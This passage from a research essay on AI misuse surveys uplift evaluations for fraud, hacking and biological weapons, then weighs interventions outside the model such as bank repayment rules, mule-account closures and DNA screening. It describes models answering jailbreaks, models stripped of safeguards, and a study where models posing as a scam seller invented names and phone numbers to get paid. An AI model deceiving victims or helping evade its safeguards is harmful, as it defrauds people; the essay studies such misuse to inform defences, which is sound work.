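The researchers wrote versions of each crime for three offenders: a person with few technical skills, a person who knows programming or security, and an organised group. Each conversation had twelve questions, two per stage. Half the conversations included an openly stated criminal purpose, and the other half included a harmless pretext, such as preparing a talk on security. The researchers ran 20,088 evaluations on 14 models, two of which had lost their safeguards through retraining.

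A language model then graded the answers from 1 to 6 on two scales. Actionability measures how readily a fraudster could use the answer. A 1 is a refusal, a 2 is generic information, a 4 is ready-to-use material, and a 6 is a tool that runs almost by itself. Information access measures how far the answer goes beyond what a web search would find.

| Answers | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
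| All models, grade 1 or 2 | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| All models, grade 4 or higher | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Models without safeguards, grade 4 or higher | 22.5% | 10.7% |

Giving a harmless pretext for a request raised the predicted grades by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information access. Larger and newer models did not clearly score higher, and a small model without safeguards gave the most actionable answers. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the tests, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, concludes that safeguards rather than capability determine the risk of misuse.

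That is reasonable as a statement about what 2025 models were willing to tell people. It is less convincing about risk, because the tests graded the models' answers without measuring whether a fraud would succeed. A perfect email from a fake boss gets the same grade whether or not the fraudster has an account to receive the payment. The tests were also text-only and used fixed questions and simple jailbreaks. The researchers didn't run web searches for comparison, relying instead on experts' judgement of what a search would find.

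The type of offender made very little difference to the grades, but only the wording of the questions varied between offenders. An organised group could earn far more than a beginner from the same answer.

AISI tested models as advisers to a human fraudster, whereas Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had models act as the fraudster. In the scam, a seller on Facebook Marketplace offers free garden furniture, asks for $70 in advance for delivery, and never delivers. Squire, who works for the security company F-Secure, had ten models play the seller, using a prompt that never mentioned a scam. In each conversation, the same model also played the buyer, who ranged from credulous to guarded.

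The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations, or 61%. Running both sides cost $18.12 in total, about 2.5 cents per payment. Only the guarded buyer, who wanted some sign that the seller was a real, findable person, usually refused to pay. Some models overcame this by inventing a name or a phone number. One of them, Kimi, gave the guarded buyer a phone number in 16 conversations and was paid in all 16.

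These rates don't predict how people would behave, because the buyers were models with instructions to seek the furniture and information that they were in a simulation. The cost figure is more useful, since it suggests the labour of chatting would hardly limit such a scam.

Squire's conclusion that the constraint is willingness rather than capability holds only for the conversation. The prompt gave the seller a finished listing and four payment accounts, and Squire says that a real scam would also need an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money. In the Cambridge price index, phone verification for one fake American account costs 26 cents on average, about ten times what the models cost per payment.

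### Hacking tests and where they stop

The 2025 framework by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind starts from crimes rather than from models. They examined more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and settled on seven types of attack:

- phishing
- malicious software
- denial of service, which floods a service with traffic
- interception of messages between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
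- attacks on previously unknown flaws
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in someone else's web page

For each type, they identified the hard stages and chose tests of the skills those stages need. To see how much easier AI makes an attack, they suggest measuring how long a stage takes, how often the AI succeeds, how much expertise the user still needs, and how easily the attacker can repeat the work on other targets. They compare this to tracking inflation with a fixed basket of goods, because researchers would repeat the measurements on the same set of attacks for each new model.

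Unlike a test score, a cost reduction can go straight into the cost-share model. But the tests that Rodriguez and colleagues ran recorded only whether the model solved each challenge. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 out of 50, including 1 of the 12 hard ones. That result is now out of date, as AISI's network tests with the Astra models show. The attack chain that Rodriguez and colleagues use also ends when the intruders do what they broke in to do, such as copying files, so it leaves out collecting and laundering a ransom.

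Neither AISI's fraud tests nor DeepMind's challenges had human participants. For *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues recruited 38 beginners, who made 101 attempts at eight hacking tasks. (A script kiddie is an attacker with little skill who relies on other people's programs.) Those with code written by mid-2025 models got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and completed more steps on seven of the eight tasks. A second, task-by-task analysis found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

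The harm from an extra step is hard to estimate. A beginner who reaches the third step of a five-step attack instead of the second still hasn't broken in, while one who reaches the fifth instead of the fourth may have. Che and colleagues also chose tasks that need few resources, because they wanted attacks a beginner might realistically try. That choice leaves out the attacks for which other inputs matter most.

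| Evaluation | Last thing measured | Treatment of the other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, fraud tests | Quality of an answer | Leaves them out |
| Squire | A simulated payment | Writes a listing and payment accounts into the prompt |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | A solved hacking challenge | Provides the target and the tools |
| Che and colleagues | Steps completed | Uses tasks that need few resources |

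### Comparing people with and without a model

Besides comparing people with and without a model, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition, in which the model works alone. Suppose that people succeed at 20% of tasks by themselves, the model at 60%, and people with the model also at 60%. The uplift ratio is 3, but people are only passing on the model's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues capture this with a second ratio, for synergy:

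$$S = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\max(\text{H}, \text{AI})}$$

The ratio here is $60/60 = 1$, so the people add nothing to what the model could do alone. This matters for forecasting because a better model will then raise the result directly, whatever the users' skills.

None of the three conditions varies the other inputs people have. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to vary factors that could increase uplift, such as training in how to use the model, extra software and repeated practice, but these all concern the model and its use.

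Researchers can't ask participants to commit real crimes, so they have to use safe stand-in tasks. One proposal is to trust a stand-in only if it predicts performance on similar tasks with an $R^2$ above 0.25, meaning it explains more than a quarter of the variation. This seems a low bar for decisions about weapons. A stand-in can also need the same skill as the real task but very different inputs. Growing harmless cells may take much the same manual skill as growing dangerous ones, but a supplier won't ask why somebody wants the harmless ones.

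For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies. (An RCT, or randomised controlled trial, assigns people to groups by chance.) The 16 studies they discussed had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. The interviewees described several problems that are unusual in other trials. A company may change a model halfway through a study without telling anyone. People in the group without AI can easily use it anyway, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere. Participants also inevitably know whether they are using a chatbot, so their expectations of AI may affect how they perform.

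One interviewee warned that a study has to pick a single path to harm, and that finding no uplift on that path doesn't rule out uplift on others. The same is true of inputs, so a trial that finds no uplift among people without a laboratory doesn't rule it out among people who have one.

### From test results to expected harm

A developer that wants to release a model needs an estimate of harm, not just a test score. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how to get from one to the other. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some level.) Their uplift model combines two curves. The first gives a beginner's chance of success after a certain amount of work, and the second shows how long beginners are willing to keep working. In simplified form, the expected number of successes is

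$$E = N \sum_t w(t)\,P(t)$$

where $N$ is the number of people who try, $w(t)$ is the share of them who give up after time $t$, and $P(t)$ is the chance of having succeeded by then. The developer estimates the risk without the AI, then with the AI but no safeguards, and finally with safeguards, which cost the user time to evade. The uplift is the difference between the risk with safeguards and the risk without the AI.

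In an invented example, 100 people try each year, and half give up after one month and half after six. Without AI, nobody succeeds within a month and 2% succeed within six, which gives one success a year. With an unrestricted model, 2% succeed within one month and 6% within six, which gives four successes. If safeguards take a month to evade, the people who quit after one month get no help from the model. The others have five months left to use it, which gives them a 5% chance of success. That gives 2.5 successes, so the safeguards cut the uplift from 3 extra successes a year to 1.5.

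The other inputs enter this model only through $P(t)$. Clymer and colleagues define a beginner as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. If that isn't enough to pay for a laboratory, $P(t)$ may stay close to zero however long the person works. The model would need separate curves for someone who already has a laboratory and for someone with training. The example safety case avoids needing them by assuming that the AI adds to the risk only by helping beginners along one path to harm. A developer would have to defend that assumption separately, and there is very little evidence on trained biologists.

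### Crossing the model with the other inputs

Researchers can test whether the other inputs matter by varying them together with the model. They give the model to a random half of the participants and, by a separate draw, give the other inputs to a random half. This produces four groups. In an invented example, their success rates are:

| | Without the other inputs | With the other inputs |
|---|---|---|
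| Without the model | 2% | 10% |
| With the model | 3% | 30% |
| Added by the model | 1 percentage point | 20 percentage points |

The model is the same in both columns, but it would add 1 point in a study of people without the other inputs and 20 points in a study of people who have them.

The smaller effect is also far harder to detect. To find a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists) at a 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

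$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

people. For 2% against 3%, this is about 3,800 a group. For 10% against 30%, it is about 60.

A trial of the median size that Paskov and colleagues report would have about 55 people in each of two groups. If participants lacked the other inputs, we would expect about one success in the group without the model and one or two in the group with it. Even with 60 people in each group, the group with the model would do no better than the other about 48% of the time, so a null result from such a trial would provide almost no evidence about the model.

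A huge trial wouldn't solve the problem either. With 3,800 people in each group, researchers could measure the 1-point effect fairly well and might correctly report that the model hardly helps people like their participants. Vaccaro and colleagues rightly say that a claim of safety needs a test showing that the effect lies within narrow limits, not just a non-significant result. But a trial of people who lack the other inputs could pass that test too, and it wouldn't show how much the model helps a gang that has them.

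The full design is affordable by comparison. The model's effect is 19 points larger with the other inputs than without them, and detecting that difference takes about 76 people in each of the four groups, or some 300 in all. (The formula is rough when a group has only one or two successes, so a careful study would use exact methods and probably recruit more.)

The 19-point difference is evidence that the inputs are complements, but it overstates how special the combination is. The model alone multiplies success by 1.5, and the other inputs alone multiply it by 5. If the two effects simply multiplied, as in the chain of probabilities, people with both would succeed 15% of the time. In this example they succeed 30% of the time, so the model also helps people who have the other inputs in a way that it can't help people who don't. Researchers should report both the difference in points and the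 comparison with the multiplied effects, because a reader who sees only the 19 points can't tell whether the effects simply multiply or the combination adds something more.

Ratios can mislead in the other direction. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest uplift a safety study should be able to detect. If the starting rate is 10%, that is a rise to 50%, which a trial with 28 people per group could detect with the 95% power they recommend. The same trial would miss a rise from 10% to 30% about half the time.

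To estimate harm from the four rates, we also need to know how many offenders have the other inputs. If 1,000 offenders lack them and 50 have them, and each makes one attempt, the model adds ten successes in each group. The 50 account for half of the extra harm, although they are less than 5% of the offenders. These counts of offenders come from outside the experiment, for example from police work or price data, and may be harder to get than the success rates.

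### Choosing what to count

Refusal counts can be a poor guide to harm. In the furniture scam, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a version of GPT-6.1 never refused to play the seller, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused or warned the buyer in only 7 of 120 conversations. The three models look almost equally unsafe by that measure, but when they played the seller, buyers paid GPT-6.1 75% of the time, Sonnet 65% and Opus 22%. Opus mostly agreed to take payment on delivery, which kept the buyer's money safe without a refusal. Squire therefore recommends scoring what happens to the other person's money.

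Fraud evaluations would ideally measure the money that the offender can keep and spend. After a victim replies, promises to pay or even completes a transfer, a bank can still freeze the money or a mule can steal it. Researchers should also measure results per week as well as per attempt. If a model lets a crew chat to ten times as many people with the same success rate, the uplift ratio per attempt is 1, meaning no change. But the crew may steal ten times as much per week, or no more than before if its bank accounts can't take any more money.

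Evaluations need to measure more than the last stage, because few participants reach it and a failure there doesn't show what went wrong. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends measuring success at several points in a procedure and observing how people use the AI, instead of asking only whether uplift occurred. For a scam crew, this could show that the model doubled the number of victims who promised to pay but didn't change how much money the crew kept. Together with a crossed design, that result would be strong evidence that something after the promise was limiting the crew.

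### Which inputs to provide, and how

Researchers can give participants a website, a list of invented customers, a budget or an equipped laboratory, but they would have to simulate money mules and banks. A mock payment system could give each participant a few accounts that close after a set number of transfers, or sooner if a transfer looks suspicious under rules that a bank helped write. By changing the number of accounts, researchers could see when a better model stops bringing in more money.

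The amount of each input that participants get should match what some real type of offender has. Giving them unlimited accounts would show what a model could do for a crew that doesn't exist. Alternatively, participants could get a budget and a price list and decide what to buy. If the prices were realistic, their choices would show what they were short of, which outsiders can rarely observe in real gangs.

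Giving people every input at once doesn't show which one made the difference. With five inputs, testing every combination with and without the model would take 64 groups. Giving some groups all five inputs and others all but one, again with and without the model, takes only 12. When the model does the work without human participants, extra groups require little more than computing time. AISI's plan to start some simulated attacks outside a network and others inside it is a simple version of this design.

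The ethical limits are fairly clear for fraud. No study should use stolen data or real mule accounts, or target people who haven't agreed to take part. These limits make studies less realistic, because participants don't risk prison when they lose a mock bank account, and a simulated mule steals the money only if the researchers program it to.

For biological weapons, the most informative test would give trained people an unrestricted model, a laboratory and dangerous materials, which no one should do. Researchers can instead use harmless materials, or test the steps separately and combine the results. Combining the results requires assuming how the steps interact, and in the Active Site trial the gains on single tasks did not multiply.

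### Whom to recruit

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, and professional fraudsters are unlikely to volunteer, so they use stand-ins, often students. Paskov and colleagues mention a study of legal work that used law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Students may be good stand-ins for beginners but are poor ones for people who already run a criminal business.

Typical offenders may also be the wrong people to imitate. Sundriyal and colleagues found that 91% of the users in their fraud communities visited once and took part in a single stage. Only 89 users took part in every stage, and together they produced more than tens of thousands of casual users did. We would learn little about those 89 from a trial that represented the average user. Former investigators or bank fraud staff might imitate them better because they know how the stages fit together, though they may be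 more skilled than most criminals.

Experience with AI matters too. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but more after the same people had practiced for six months. Randomly assigning the other inputs doesn't remove this problem, so it is better to measure people's experience beforehand and give every group a similar mix.

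Che and colleagues report that weaker participants gained the most. Among people who did tasks both with and without AI-written code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the best performers. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since people who had bad luck on their first task tend to do better on the next one anyway. The study also measured only progress on hacking tasks, and a weak hacker may have no way to profit from that progress, so the result doesn't show that AI helps weak offenders most in practice.

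### What to report

Published studies often leave out the details that readers need. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that developers' summaries may not reveal whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the task was a multiple-choice exam. A report of an uplift study should at least give:

- the exact model, the dates and which safeguards were on
- which tools the comparison group had
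- which other inputs participants received, and how much of each
- participants' training and experience with AI
- the number of people and successes in every group, with intervals for both the difference and the ratio
- the smallest effect that the study was likely to detect
- what went wrong, including cheating and changes to the model

The last item can change how we read a result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, models did not improve beginners' scores on a test with long written answers. The paper discloses that the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions for that test, and that models sometimes refused to help. Without this information, a reader might conclude that models can't help with long answers. It also notes that a new model, Claude Opus 4, came out halfway through the study, although only 11% of participants used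 it.

Researchers have good reason to withhold details that would help criminals. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes keep a restricted register where researchers record their plans before collecting data. Independent reviewers could then check the methods without making them public. Inputs described in general terms, such as "ten mock bank accounts", would rarely need that protection.

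### Is testing the model alone a safe upper bound?

Supporters of model-only tests can reply that leaving out the other inputs is prudent. Nobody knows exactly what offenders have, so a developer should assume they have everything else they need and test only what the model can do. If the model is harmless even then, it is also harmless in the hands of real offenders, who have less. They can also argue that limiting the supply of bank accounts in a test just gives developers an excuse to release dangerous models.

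If a test provides every other input and the model still fails, that suggests real attackers would fail too. For example, if a model without safeguards can't break into a network even with expert help and a good starting position, a criminal using the same model from a worse position probably can't either. Assuming that attackers have the other inputs also makes sense for biological weapons, because one mistake could kill a great many people and a developer can't check who has a laboratory.

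But a test that ignores the other inputs may be run on people who lack them. In the crossed example, researchers who gave the model to people with nothing else would measure a 1-point effect. The effect would be 20 times as large for people who have the other inputs, so a trial with beginners who have only the model gives something closer to a lower bound than an upper bound.

A model-only test can also underestimate what a model can do, because a better prompt or an extra tool may bring out an ability that the testers missed. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They suggest a safety margin, so that a model that comes close to doing something dangerous counts as able to do it. AISI used fixed questions and simple jailbreaks and did not try to find the most its models could do. Its researchers say that more skilled attacks would probably get more out of the models.

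Even a well-run test covers only the tasks its designers chose, so a test of persuasive writing won't show whether a model can forge identity documents or recruit mules. A test that bounds the chance of success per attempt also doesn't bound total harm, because attackers can make many more attempts with a cheap model.

Even a valid upper bound can be too high to be useful. If every new model gets full marks for writing scam messages, a developer that treats the score as the risk has to restrict all of them equally, including for the translators and shopkeepers who use them honestly. The developer also can't tell from the score whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one. Squire expects the furniture scam test to stop distinguishing between models in this way, because Kimi already gets money from all four types of buyer most of the time. Once several models do so, the test will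 need buyers who are harder to scam.

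## Choosing where to intervene outside the model

If an experiment showed that a crew's bank accounts limit how much it can steal, a government still wouldn't know whether to target the accounts. Crews might replace them within a day, or banks might not be able to close them without cutting off thousands of honest customers.

### Five criteria

An intervention point is a stage or supplier in the value chain where someone can act to reduce harm. Five questions help in comparing them:

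1. Does the input bind, or could someone remove enough of it to make it bind?
2. How many suppliers are there?
3. How fast does the supply recover?
4. Who can act, and do they have a reason to?
5. What do legitimate users lose?

An input that isn't currently limiting misuse can still be a good place to intervene if it has few suppliers and new ones are slow to appear. One example is the merchant accounts that sellers of pirated software use to take card payments.

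The input that most limits misuse is often hard to restrict. For many criminal crews, that input may well be mule accounts, the bank accounts used to move stolen money. But these accounts belong to hundreds of thousands of people, so no single arrest or closure makes much difference. A measure against mules has to change what every bank does.

### Less text or less cash-out

In the fixed-proportions example, a crew had enough text for 200 thefts a week and enough cash-out for 20. Each measure below changes one of those invented amounts:

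| Measure | Text | Cash-out | Thefts a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Halve the text | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Cut the text by 95% | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Halve the cash-out | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Halve the cash-out, and the crew replaces 60% of the loss | 200 | 16 | 16 |

Safeguards would have to remove more than 90% of the text to prevent any thefts. Halving the crew's cash-out capacity prevents ten thefts a week at first. If the crew then replaces 60% of the lost capacity with new mules, it can commit six of those ten thefts again, and the measure prevents only four.

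At €100 a theft, those four thefts come to €400 a week. A measure that costs banks and their customers €1,000 a week would not be worthwhile, even though it restricts the binding input.

How quickly the crew recovers affects whether a one-off raid or a permanent rule prevents more thefts. Suppose a raid halves the crew's cash-out and the crew then restores one unit a week. The raid prevents ten thefts in the first week, nine in the second and so on, for a total of 55. A permanent rule that prevents four thefts a week would pass that total in the fourteenth week.

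Where the model is the scarce input, as it can be for fake sexual images, the same arithmetic makes it the better target.

### Making banks repay victims

The best-measured intervention is a British scheme that began on 7 October 2024. It requires banks and other payment firms to repay most people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half. Before the scheme, the receiving bank had much less financial reason to look for money mules among its customers.

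The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced the scheme, commissioned a consultancy to assess it. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) compares the first year with 2023, using data from 19 firms that handle 95% of these transfers. ("APP" stands for authorised push payment, a transfer that the account holder makes.) Losses were about 21% lower, a fall of £73 million a year. Other measures also improved:

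| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | about 39,600 | about 34,700 |
| Share of losses repaid | 54% | 65% |

The scheme applied to every firm at once, leaving no comparison group, so the best evidence that it caused the fall comes from differences between firms. Before the scheme, the worst firms received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total transfers, as the best. The five worst firms then cut their rates by 52–94%, while the five best cut theirs by 23% at most. We would expect this if the scheme was responsible, because the worst firms had the most to lose. Some of the difference may be chance, because firms with an unusually bad year tend to do better afterwards. Another rule change that month let firms hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days.

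UK Finance reported that authorised losses rose in 2025, but its figures broadly agree with the evaluation once investment scams are excluded. UK Finance counts a loss when a bank closes the case, whereas Frontier Economics counted it when the victim paid. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the cases UK Finance counted in 2025 probably began before the scheme.

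The evaluation therefore can't show whether the scheme has reduced scams like the fake trading site. The scheme might not protect the bus driver, because it excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts.

Some of the fraud also seems to have moved. Losses on transfers to foreign accounts, which the scheme doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the scheme caused the whole £39 million increase, fraudsters recovered about 53% of the £73 million they lost at home. Frontier Economics couldn't determine the actual share. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since early 2023, and the main estimate already includes many of them.

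Firms' costs and possible displacement nearly cancel the measured benefit. Firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net gain of £17–29 million. Scams that victims hadn't yet reported might add £18 million to the benefit. Subtracting the £39 million of possible displacement then gives a result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the scheme was worthwhile, because fraud would probably have grown without it, partly through AI. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The calculation also excludes the distress that the scheme may have spared roughly 34,800 people a year.

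The results suggest that a measure outside the model can reduce some kinds of fraud even while models improve. They don't show that safeguards in the models would have achieved less, because nobody ran that comparison.

Few other measures have been evaluated this way. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), the report of an anti-crime coalition's summit, puts compliance spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and notes that nobody measures how much crime it prevents.

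### Holding payments and finding mules

FATF calls the first 24 to 72 hours after a scam critical for freezing the money (Muncaster, 2026, *Anti-Money Laundering Watchdog FATF Targets Scam Compounds*). But more than half of the money in the Lloyds Bank records left the mule's account within an hour. A bank that acts on a complaint the next morning will usually have to trace the money through other accounts. FATF cites a survey in which only 4% of scam victims worldwide recovered their losses.

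Holding a payment before it leaves the victim's account avoids having to recover the money later. It also gives the victim time to talk to a relative or the bank, although a scammer with a chatbot can use the same time to reassure the victim. In Hong Kong and Singapore, bank staff and police officers work side by side in anti-scam centres. GCFFC lists these centres among the measures that work because they stop money before it leaves, but it gives no figures for how much they stop.

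British banks also close more mule accounts every year. They closed 238,396 suspected mule accounts in 2025, according to a headline in AMLP Forum's *GI-TOC report mapping the landscape of the global scam centre phenomenon*. That was about 5% more than in 2024. Like the rise in 2024, this increase could reflect better detection or more mules.

Mules removed by one bank can quickly open accounts at another if banks don't warn each other. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Firms’ use of the National Fraud Database (NFD)* found that 25 firms removed 194,084 customers for acting as mules between January 2022 and September 2023, but reported only 37% of them to the national fraud database. Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* notes that closed accounts do reappear elsewhere.

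The payment firms that receive the money are a more concentrated target than the mules. One digital finance firm received a fifth of the money that Lloyds tracked. In another case, the FCA forced the payments company Euro Exchange Securities into administration in June 2026 over fears of money laundering.

Insurance Journal's *UK Payments Firm Moved Billions for Risky Clients Before FCA Seizure* (2026) reports that a payments company moved £2.1 billion in more than 20,000 payments in a year, almost all of the money for 14 clients it had itself rated high-risk. If the payments were laundering money, as feared, closing one such company could disrupt far more laundering than closing thousands of mule accounts, at least until its clients find another.

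The US Treasury has relied more on persuasion. In September 2026, its financial crime unit, FinCEN, published an analysis of 33,904 bank reports on suspected cryptocurrency investment scams, which covered about $12.7 billion in transactions. It also sent banks a list of warning signs and encouraged them to share information, with legal protection if they do. Sharing should help because, according to The Record's *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports*, a bank typically sees only one phase of a scam. But a British bank might have to repay half the loss, while a US bank that ignores FinCEN's advice does not, and there is no measured effect yet.

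### Huione, Prince Group and smaller compounds

Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate, looked like an excellent place to intervene because it ran both a large "guarantee" marketplace for scammers and laundering services. In 2025, FinCEN acted against it under Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets the agency cut a foreign institution off from American banks. ACAMS Today, a trade magazine, describes this as a shift from targeting individual scammers to targeting the financial infrastructure behind them.

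The messaging app Telegram closed Huione's marketplace channels in May 2025. Many sellers moved to a rival called Tudou Guarantee, in which Huione owned a stake. Within weeks, the cryptocurrency-tracing company Elliptic reported that Tudou's daily trade had nearly caught up with Huione's. The supply was concentrated, but it recovered quickly because the sellers needed little more than a new chat channel and someone to hold the deposits. They may still have lost money and customers because of the closure. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many scams it prevented.

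In October 2025, the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Prince Group, another Cambodian conglomerate, which they accused of running scam compounds. American prosecutors charged its chairman, Chen Zhi, and sought forfeiture of bitcoin then worth about $15 billion. Criminal groups mostly have to pay for expansion out of profits, so taking that much money from one could slow its growth for years. But its rivals keep their workers and launderers, and may take over its business.

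Large compounds are also giving way to smaller ones. Muncaster reports FATF's finding that scammers increasingly work from rented rooms, coffee shops and moving vehicles. Deccan Chronicle's *Scam Networks Shift To Smaller Operations* (2026) reports FATF's warning that fewer visible compounds doesn't mean the networks or their money have shrunk.

In November 2026, FATF therefore proposed that governments shift their attention from buildings to leaders, recruiters and traffickers. It also wants authorities, banks, technology companies and phone companies to share information, act faster across borders, protect trafficked workers and keep updating their methods. Countries are better at tracing money after a scam than at preventing one, so FATF asks them to do more beforehand against fraudulent advertising, recruitment, malicious websites and suspicious phone numbers.

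These targets differ a lot on the five criteria. A new web address costs a crew very little, so blocking addresses achieves little unless it happens within hours. Advertising is more promising, because a few large platforms sell much of it and can check who is buying. A crew whose advertising account is blocked needs a believable identity and a means of payment to open another, and these are harder to get than a new web address.

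### Phone numbers and DNA orders

Controls on SIM cards make fake accounts more expensive. At the Japanese price of about $5 an account, phone verification would be a serious expense for someone who wants 10,000 fake accounts, but it would hardly matter to a crew that expects €40,000 from one victim. Buyers can also use numbers from a cheaper country when an account's origin doesn't matter to the platform or the audience.

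A narrower measure is to ban SIM farms, as British ministers said in 2025 they would. Few honest people own one, so a ban would burden legitimate users much less than compulsory registration does. But it would only affect suppliers in one country.

For biological weapons, the closest equivalent is DNA synthesis screening. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Honest researchers lose little but time. But there are dozens of suppliers, and a dangerous customer needs only one that doesn't check properly. In a test researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised orders they should have stopped.

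Legal requirements for screening have been weak. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but it didn't require every supplier to screen. In May 2025, a presidential order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in the EU.

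Researchers can measure how many disguised DNA orders get through screening, but they can't count the attacks it prevents because attempts are so rare. A fall from 36 of 38 orders to one or two would be a large improvement, though screening would still protect only against attackers who have to order DNA.

### When to restrict the model

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, for example in email filters and web browsers. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a swindler, whereas an email service has data on where the message comes from, how many people receive it and where its links lead. On this view, developers who try to make a model impossible to misuse will either block many honest users or fail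 to stop determined criminals.

*Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025) defends some limits on what models can do and who can use them. It accepts that such limits may reduce legitimate use more than misuse (an unfavourable "Misuse–Use Tradeoff"), so it recommends them only when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and a targeted restriction is available. It also calls for new restrictions on the non-AI inputs, such as DNA screening.

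Both positions include defences outside the model, but they differ mainly on how often restricting the model adds enough protection to outweigh its drawbacks. The case for restriction is weak for phishing emails, because filters and banks can act later and honest businesses write millions of similar messages. A tool that predicts new toxins has far fewer legitimate users, and later defences might fail, so limiting access to it is easier to justify.

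The case for safeguards in the model is strongest when the other inputs are plentiful, as with fake sexual images, or when the harm is so extreme that even a small reduction in its probability is worth a lot. Someone who wants to prevent a pandemic shouldn't rely on laboratory skill remaining scarce, because the evidence about trained biologists is so limited.

In the third, the AI company can see misuse before anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context is convincing for a single email, but a company can look at everything an account does. When a criminal used Claude to extort 17 organisations, each victim could see one break-in, while Anthropic could see the pattern across all of them. A ban may come too late for the first victims but early enough for the rest, and the company can tell banks and the police what it learns.

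All three depend on the user needing that company's model. The developer of an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves, can't see misuse or withdraw access. Suppose a weak open-weight model could write enough text for 25 of the crew's thefts a week. Even if every AI company blocked the crew, the crew would still commit 20.

Where a better model does make a difference, safeguards can delay misuse. If downloadable models catch up with the Astra models during 2027, as the NCSC expects, restrictions on today's best models might give defenders a year or so to fix their networks. The delay would be temporary, but it could be very valuable if defenders use it.

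### What legitimate users lose

British financial firms ended 453,230 customer relationships over financial crime in the year to 2025, ten times the 45,091 they ended in the year to 2017, according to the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026). The figures don't show how many of these customers had done nothing wrong. As a hypothetical example, if 5% of the latest closures were mistakes, about 23,000 innocent customers would have lost an account in one year.

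Some guilty customers may also suffer more than they deserve. TLT's *Inside the minds of money mules*, a law firm's summary of research for the British Home Office, reports that 36% of mule activities happened only once. Banks closed some people's accounts without explanation, and some mules received a fraud marker, which can make it hard to get credit, insurance or a job in finance. The summary mentions a possible link between these consequences and further crime. A teenager who lent out an account once and can no longer get a normal one may be easier to recruit again, so harsh closures could add to the supply of mules.

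Sharing more data makes this trade-off harder. It stops a real mule from moving to another bank, but one bank's mistake can then follow an innocent person to every other bank. It also gives more companies access to people's transactions and messages. Banks are often unsure what the law lets them share, and GCFFC reports that legal uncertainty leads to caution and "de-risking", in which banks drop whole groups of customers instead of assessing each one. Any sharing scheme should include a quick way for people to challenge mistaken markers that have spread, even though this costs banks money.

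Stricter identity checks exclude people who have no documents. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people lack official proof of identity. If buying a SIM card requires a passport, a fraudster may just pay a few dollars for a card registered to someone else, while a refugee without a passport goes without a phone. The rule also makes anonymous calls harder for people with good reasons to hide, such as a journalist's source or someone escaping a violent partner.

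The British repayment scheme seems to have had milder side effects so far. Frontier Economics found that additional checks fell mainly on riskier payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges. It found no sign that people had become careless because they expected their money back, though only 24% of consumers knew about the scheme. The burden varied between firms. At one, the increase in repayments equalled 2.6% of revenue, and some firms worried that such costs would discourage new competitors or lead firms to turn away risky customers.

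### Who should pay

AI developers, banks and platforms all gain when one of the others stops a scam. Suppose a social network could prevent €30 million of fraud a year by spending €10 million on checking advertisers. Society would gain €20 million, but if the network doesn't pay for any of the fraud, it has little financial reason to act. If it had to repay more than a third of those losses, checking advertisers would be cheaper than repaying them. The banks could pay for the checks, but each would prefer the others to do so.

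In Britain, payment firms pay for the repayment scheme, although much of the fraud begins elsewhere. Frontier Economics cites these figures from the PSR:

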